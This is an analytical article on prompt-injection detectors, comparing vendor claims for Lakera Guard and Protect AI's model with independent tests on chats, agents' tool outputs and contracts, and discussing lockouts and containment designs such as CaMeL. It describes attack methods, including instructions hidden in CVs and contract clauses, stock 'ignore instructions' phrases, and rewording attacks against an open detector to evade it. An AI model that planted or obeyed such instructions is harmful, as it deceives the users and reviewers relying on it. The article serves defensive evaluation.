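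The main difference is that a Gandalf player sees a reply within seconds and tries again, while a candidate who hides a line in a CV writes it once and may learn only whether they get an interview. Blocking a session after three flags does little against this candidate, because the session belongs to the recruiter, who would be locked out after opening three such CVs.

Harm is also easier to recognise in the Gandalf game, because its filters can search for a known secret. An agent that a stranger tricks into forwarding an email may properly forward emails many times a day, so whether the action is wrong depends on who wanted it. The planted instruction may also be one sentence in a long, otherwise harmless document, while a Gandalf prompt is usually an attack from beginning to end.

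Two of Lakera's competitors have doubts about such data, though they have an interest in saying so. Protect AI called games a good way to raise awareness but wanted more manual attacks on specific uses. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* criticises hacking contests in general for having narrow goals that don't match real attacks well. Lakera has since moved closer to real applications with its 2025 sequel, Agent Breaker, which gives players ten AI applications to attack, according to GamesBeat's *Lakera launches hacking sim Gandalf*.

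### The vendors' numbers

The companies' headline figures are high, but each describes something different.

| Source | Attacks detected | False positives | Speed | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, open model | 99.74% recall | About 9%, calculated from its other figures | 8 to 421 milliseconds on average | 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training; speed tested separately on eight set-ups |
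| Lakera, product page | 97.7% score on its own benchmark | 0.16% | Under 17 milliseconds | Benchmark for the score; no method given for the rest |
| Check Point, on Lakera, 2025 | Above 98% | Below 0.5% | Under 50 milliseconds | No method given |

Protect AI does not publish a false positive rate, but its other figures are enough to calculate one. Its model classified 95.25 per cent of all prompts correctly, and its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were attacks, was 91.59 per cent. Together with the recall, these figures mean that about half the test prompts were attacks and that the model flagged about 9 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, the recruiter with 10,000 CVs, ten of them hostile, would have to check about 930 honest ones. At the 0.16 per cent in Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, the number would be about 16. The rates may differ partly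 because the companies tested on different text, as the experiment with borderline prompts suggests. Lakera does not describe the text it used.

The speed figures are easier to accept. Protect AI's classifier took about 8 milliseconds on a machine with a graphics processor and optimised software, and 421 milliseconds on the slowest ordinary server the company tried. Even the slower time is tolerable for an application that waits seconds for an LLM's answer.

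Lakera's 97.7 per cent comes from its Prompt Injection Test, or PINT, introduced in 2024. The benchmark has 3,007 English inputs. Some are injections and jailbreaks, sometimes buried in long documents, and the rest are ordinary chats, public documents and harmless texts that resemble attacks. The score covers both attacks and harmless inputs, so it is not a recall figure. In results that Lakera (2024) published and later updated, Lakera Guard came first with 98.1 per cent, ahead of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails with 92.8, Protect AI's model with 91.6 and Meta's Prompt Guard with 90.4.

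Lakera keeps the dataset private so that nobody can train on it. In its webinar announcement *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, the company warns that 99 per cent accuracy on a public dataset does not make a detector effective in practice, because developers have tuned their products to the public tests. Researchers can ask for access, and Lakera promises never to train its detector directly on the test inputs.

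Lakera calls the benchmark neutral, but it is hard to see how it could be when the company chose the inputs, runs the test and has its own product in first place. Some of the attacks come from Lakera's private database, including attempts by Gandalf players. A detector trained on other attacks from the same players has an advantage even if it has never seen the ones in the test. The benchmark also penalizes Protect AI's model for missing jailbreaks, which Protect AI built it to ignore. A test run by an outside body with its own attacks could show how much of Lakera's lead these choices explain.

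### The case for one more layer

The vendors' best argument, which doesn't depend on the exact figures, is that an imperfect detector can be worthwhile as one layer of defence among several. Pfister and colleagues write that no existing defence is perfect, and Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* states that the company's own detector is "not immune to adaptive attacks". But many attackers copy prompts that have worked elsewhere, and a small classifier can stop those with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to run the LLM. The remaining attackers have to find new wording, which takes time and usually some failed attempts.

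Those failures are useful to the defender. F5's detector, for example, can let a suspicious prompt through with a warning attached, so a company can watch for attacks without blocking customers by mistake. If one account sets off the detector ten times in an hour, the security team can investigate before it tries again. Watts said Lakera's customers get "visibility, protection, and control". Visibility may be the most dependable of the three, since permissions and sandboxes limit the damage from an attack but may not reveal that anyone is attempting one.

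This works best against direct injection, where repeated attempts come from the same user. An indirect attacker can test attacks elsewhere, for example by downloading Protect AI's model, which is open to anyone, and rewording an attack until it passes, without alerting anyone. It is harder to test attacks against a private detector such as Lakera Guard, although a free account allows 10,000 requests a month.

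In their marketing, vendors use OWASP's list to show that customers need a detection layer. Lakera's product page describes Lakera Guard's capabilities as "guided by OWASP Top 10 for LLMs". Protect AI's scanner manual cites the top entry, LLM01, and adds that it is crucial to monitor and validate prompts. Pfister and colleagues also cite OWASP when they call prompt attacks the most serious of the new vulnerabilities. The ranking supports the claim that the problem matters, but it is not an endorsement of detectors, which OWASP's 2026 edition places below limits on what an application can do.

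### What the buyers did with the products

Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025. In October, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it had fully integrated Protect AI's technology into version 2.0 of its AI security platform, Prisma AIRS. Check Point agreed to buy Lakera in September 2025 (Mozilla.ai's guide wrongly names Cisco as the buyer). It now calls Lakera's two main products AI Agent Security and AI Red Teaming. Check Point (2026) has since added AI security to its network firewalls, so that customers can monitor prompts and agents' actions without new equipment.

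LLM Guard is no longer maintained. Its repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post by Ben on the blog of Grepture, which sells a competing product. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* dates the last release to May 2025 and adds that Protect AI's published models are no longer maintained either. Both the toolkit and the detector still work. But Protect AI had presented cheap retraining, perhaps every week, as a main advantage of small classifiers. Anyone who still runs the open model now has a fixed detector, while attackers can change their wording.

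## Whether detection products give real protection

Willison argues that the success rates of detectors would be unacceptable anywhere else in security. He calls catching 95 per cent of attacks a failing grade, because attackers look for the other 5 per cent. No bank would run its website on a database that let through one SQL injection in twenty, because attackers would soon learn which one worked and keep using it.

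Schulhoff objects to how vendors get such figures. They usually run a fixed set of prompts through the guardrail and count how many get past. But people wrote those prompts to beat other systems, and someone attacking this guardrail would write new ones. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported that defences that did well against fixed prompts did far worse against adaptive attackers. Schulhoff also argues that no test can cover all possible prompts, because there are vastly more of them than atoms in the universe. This argument is less convincing, since spam filters face just as many possible emails and are still useful.

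Schulhoff also thinks guardrails make companies overconfident. A company that believes its detector catches 99 per cent of attacks may give an agent access that it would otherwise withhold, and could end up worse off than with no detector. Schulhoff also does not accept that guardrails deter attackers. In live contests, guardrails slowed entrants down a little, but the entrants kept going until they got through. Criminals may be easier to deter than entrants who are there to break a guardrail, because criminals can look for an easier target.

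The NCSC's advice is milder. David C tells security teams that no product can fully remove the risk, and advises them to beware any that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A trained classifier is more flexible than a list of phrases, but how much more depends on what it has learned.

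Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* describes how buyers can be misled even when no one lies. Customers trying out a guardrail often don't know how to write a realistic attack, so they ask the vendor how to test it, which Mindgard calls "marking your own homework". Mindgard says it has yet to see a guardrail that its own adaptive attacks could not bypass, but it names no products and gives no figures. It still considers guardrails a valuable layer of defence.

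Two of these critics also have commercial interests. Mindgard sells security testing, and Schulhoff sells courses, a certification exam, private attack testing and advice, so both gain if buyers distrust vendors' figures. However, Schulhoff tells most companies not to pay for tests of the model alone, which doesn't help sales. The NCSC is a government body with no competing product.

### What the error rates mean in use

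Suppose a company's assistant handles a million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks. Its detector has a recall of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, roughly the figures Check Point advertises for Lakera's detector. Each day it flags 99 attacks and about 5,000 harmless inputs, so about one flag in fifty is a real attack. If checking a flag takes two minutes, the company needs more than 20 full-time reviewers. If it blocks flagged inputs automatically, it rejects about 5,000 legitimate requests a day to stop 99 attacks. That might be acceptable for an agent that moves money but not for an assistant that answers questions about opening hours.

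Locking out an attacker after a few flags can give more protection than several extra points of recall, provided that the attacker can't easily come back. In the earlier example, an attacker has a 64 per cent chance of beating a detector with 95 per cent recall within 20 independent attempts. If the company locks the attacker out after three flags, the attack succeeds only if one of the first three attempts passes, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent. Without the lockout, the detector would need a recall of about 99.2 per cent to keep the chance that low over 20 attempts. But if the attacker opens six more accounts and makes up to three attempts from each, the chance rises to 66 per cent.

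Lockouts help much less against indirect injection, because the flags count against the user, such as the recruiter with the hostile CVs, and not the attacker. The company can block the sender, but a new address is easy to get. An attacker can also send the same message once to each of a thousand companies, so that no company sees more than one flag. These attempts are not independent, because a detector normally gives the same text the same score each time, so wording that gets past one customer's copy will probably get past the others.

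### Tests on unfamiliar text

Because attacks are rare, *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors at thresholds that flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless inputs. Meta's Prompt Guard caught 9 per cent of attacks, version 2 of Protect AI's model caught none, and the detector trained for the paper caught 65 per cent. With that detector, the company with a million inputs would have about 1,000 false alarms a day and miss 35 of the 100 attacks.

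Their detector had some advantages. They trained it on another part of the same benchmark, although with different source texts and attack phrases, and it is more than 40 times the size of Protect AI's. But a version built on the same base model as Protect AI's still caught 31 per cent, so better training data explains much of the improvement.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested Protect AI's toolkit LLM Guard on collections of prompts that it had not been tuned for. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, it caught 33 per cent of the attacks in a standard collection, more than any detector they had trained for comparison. In another collection, the harmless prompts deliberately included words typical of attacks, such as "ignore" and "system". There LLM Guard caught one of 339 attacks (0.3 per cent), while a simple word-frequency model caught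 54 per cent. Most real traffic would be easier, but the result suggests that LLM Guard relies heavily on vocabulary.

An agent's detector mostly reads the records, lists and confirmations that tools return. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) collected such outputs from two simulated environments, AgentDojo (office work, travel and banking) and τ-bench (customer service). Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without an LLM, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Version 2 of Protect AI's detector flagged 30 per cent of them in AgentDojo and 67 per cent in τ-bench. If a single flag stops a task, the detector would have stopped 69 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks and 80 per cent of the τ-bench tasks with no attacker present. PIGuard, a detector from university researchers, gave its highest possible score to the message "Password updated."

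A detector that Horizon Labs released in 2026 did better, and it flagged almost no harmless outputs. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it caught 82 per cent of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. It had been trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, but Liu searched five of its training datasets and found none of the test attacks. PIGuard, whose training data included emails and tables from the BIPIA benchmark, caught 95 per cent of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2 per cent in AgentDojo. Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it inside a tool's output. Liu concludes that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training text.

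None of these researchers tested Lakera Guard. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom worked for a guardrail vendor, tested it in *BELLS-O*, a comparison of 33 systems. Lakera Guard caught 95.6 per cent of the injections in two public collections, the highest share of any system, but flagged 14.4 per cent of the harmless prompts. At that rate, the recruiter with 10,000 CVs would have to check about 1,440 honest ones, compared with 16 at Lakera's advertised rate of 0.16 per cent. According to *Gate AI* (2026), a competing vendor's evaluation, Lakera's advertised range of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent comes from an internal benchmark.

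The test by Waibl and colleagues therefore supports Lakera's claim about attacks but not its claim about false alarms. It was a single run with default settings and fixed attacks, and a more lenient setting would presumably have lowered both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. PIGuard did very well on the same prompts, catching 92.1 per cent of attacks with 0.3 per cent false positives. That is hard to reconcile with its results on agents unless its performance depends heavily on the type of text.

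### Instructions hidden in contracts

Contract review is a hard test for detectors because the document comes from the other side of a negotiation and is full of legitimate commands. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) ran eleven freely downloadable detectors on 683 private and 510 public contracts. They also planted nine instructions, one at a time, in 60 contracts from each collection. Some were blunt orders to ignore previous instructions, while others were in legal language, such as a clause stating that any AI system reviewing the agreement "shall" record that it contains no service-level commitments.

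Protect AI's version 2 flagged 61 per cent of the clean private contracts and 43 per cent of the clean public ones. Version 1 flagged under 3 per cent of each but missed nearly all the attacks. The Horizon Labs detector, which did very well on agents' tool outputs, flagged 15 per cent of the clean private contracts and 12 per cent of the public ones. Heimann and colleagues also wrote five simple text patterns based on well-known attack phrases, which caught 22 per cent of the attacks and flagged almost no clean contracts. No detector clearly beat these patterns on both measures.

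The detectors missed attacks partly because of the surrounding text. Version 1 of Protect AI's model flagged three of the four blunt attacks on their own, but only 2 per cent of the contracts that contained them. Seven of the eleven detectors also gave an instruction a lower score when it was addressed to an AI system instead of to "you", although few legitimate clauses contain instructions for software.

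The table compares recall with each detector's threshold set to allow 1 per cent false positives. The researchers mostly chose these thresholds using the test data, which makes the detectors look better than they are.

| Text screened | Tested by | Protect AI, version 2 | Best detector in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats and application prompts | Jacob and colleagues | 2% | 95% (their own) |
| Agents' tool outputs, AgentDojo | Liu | 0.5% | 82% (Horizon Labs) |
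| Agents' tool outputs, τ-bench | Liu | 10% | 100% (Horizon Labs) |
| Emails, tables and code, BIPIA | Liu | 0.7% | 95% (PIGuard) |
| Public contracts | Heimann and colleagues | 2% | 31.5% (Horizon Labs) |
| Private contracts | Heimann and colleagues | 0% | 38% (Horizon Labs) |

Claude Opus 4.8, a large general-purpose model, did far better on the contracts. Heimann and colleagues asked it whether each excerpt contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. It always gave the attacked version of a contract a higher score than the original, and it flagged no clean contracts. The researchers also had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read everything and Opus check whatever Haiku flagged. This caught 90 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone.

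This is the most encouraging result for detection in general, though not for the small classifiers that companies have mostly used. But the attacks were fixed, so none were tailored to fool Opus, and a model that checks for injections has to read the hostile text, which exposes it to injection too. The test did not include Lakera Guard. The three researchers work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company with a commercial interest in showing that its kind of product can be made safe. They also note that few attacks of this kind have been documented outside research.

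### What the vendors can reply

Vendors can fairly reply to Willison's failing grade that they offer a layer of defence rather than complete protection. The lockout example shows how an imperfect detector can help against someone who has to keep trying from one account. Liu and Mindgard both accept the use of detectors alongside other defences. But the vendors' reply holds only if a company doesn't give its agent extra access because it has a detector, and a headline figure of 98 per cent encourages companies to grant that access.

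Defenders of commercial detectors can also say that most of these tests concern free models, some of them old. Protect AI's model is no longer maintained, while Lakera can keep training on new attacks. The results from Horizon Labs and Jacob and colleagues show that better training data can make a large difference. But for buyers, even the best detector's success on one kind of text was a poor guide to its success on another. There is little reason to expect commercial products to be different, and the outside test of Lakera Guard covered only short public prompts.

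Some false alarms come from how a customer sets up the product. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20 to 6.7 per cent, and it caught about as many attacks as before. The change helped at the normal threshold, but PIGuard still caught only 3 per cent of attacks when Liu held false positives to 1 per cent.

Lakera partly agrees with its critics about fixed tests. Its paper *Gandalf the Red* also criticizes lists of prompts that never change, yet Lakera advertises a score from its own fixed benchmark. A better test would run a current commercial detector on a customer's real traffic, pay skilled attackers to adapt to it, and report how many got through before the customer noticed. Mindgard, which would be well placed to sell such a test, recommends something similar.

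### Containment and its price

The critics would rather focus on containment. David C advises developers to assume that anyone who can influence the model can use all its tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary code that prompts can't override. For example, the code might stop an email assistant from sending anything outside the company, or require approval before a purchasing agent spends more than £50. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to succeed, and the failures can reveal the attack even if no detector recognises the text.

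CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes this further by separating planning from reading. When a user asks an assistant to forward the day's operational emails to a chief of staff, one model sees only the request and writes a short program to fetch today's messages, decide which are operational, and send those to the chief of staff. A second model reads the messages but has no tools and can only report which ones look operational. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of data, and checks every action against a set of rules. A hostile email might cause the second model to class it as operational, but it can't add a recipient, because the address comes from the user's request.

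Schulhoff originally wrote that this kind of attack would defeat CaMeL whenever a task needed permission to both read and send email. In February 2026 Schulhoff added a correction saying that the post had mischaracterised CaMeL's design and that the attack does not work against it.

CaMeL's protection limits what an agent can do. In its designers' tests, it completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict ones will interrupt users for approval. The design is least suited to requests such as "do what my landlord's email asks", where the plan depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. Simpler limits also block useful work, though on a smaller scale. For example, an assistant that can't write to anyone outside the company can't answer customers.

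Containment also does little for an application that only outputs a judgement. The CV screener and a contract reviewer that answers yes or no have no dangerous tools to remove. Ordinary code can check that a clause the model quotes is in the contract, but not that the model gave proper weight to the other clauses. For these applications, the remaining protection is a detector tested on the same kind of document, or a person who also reads the document.
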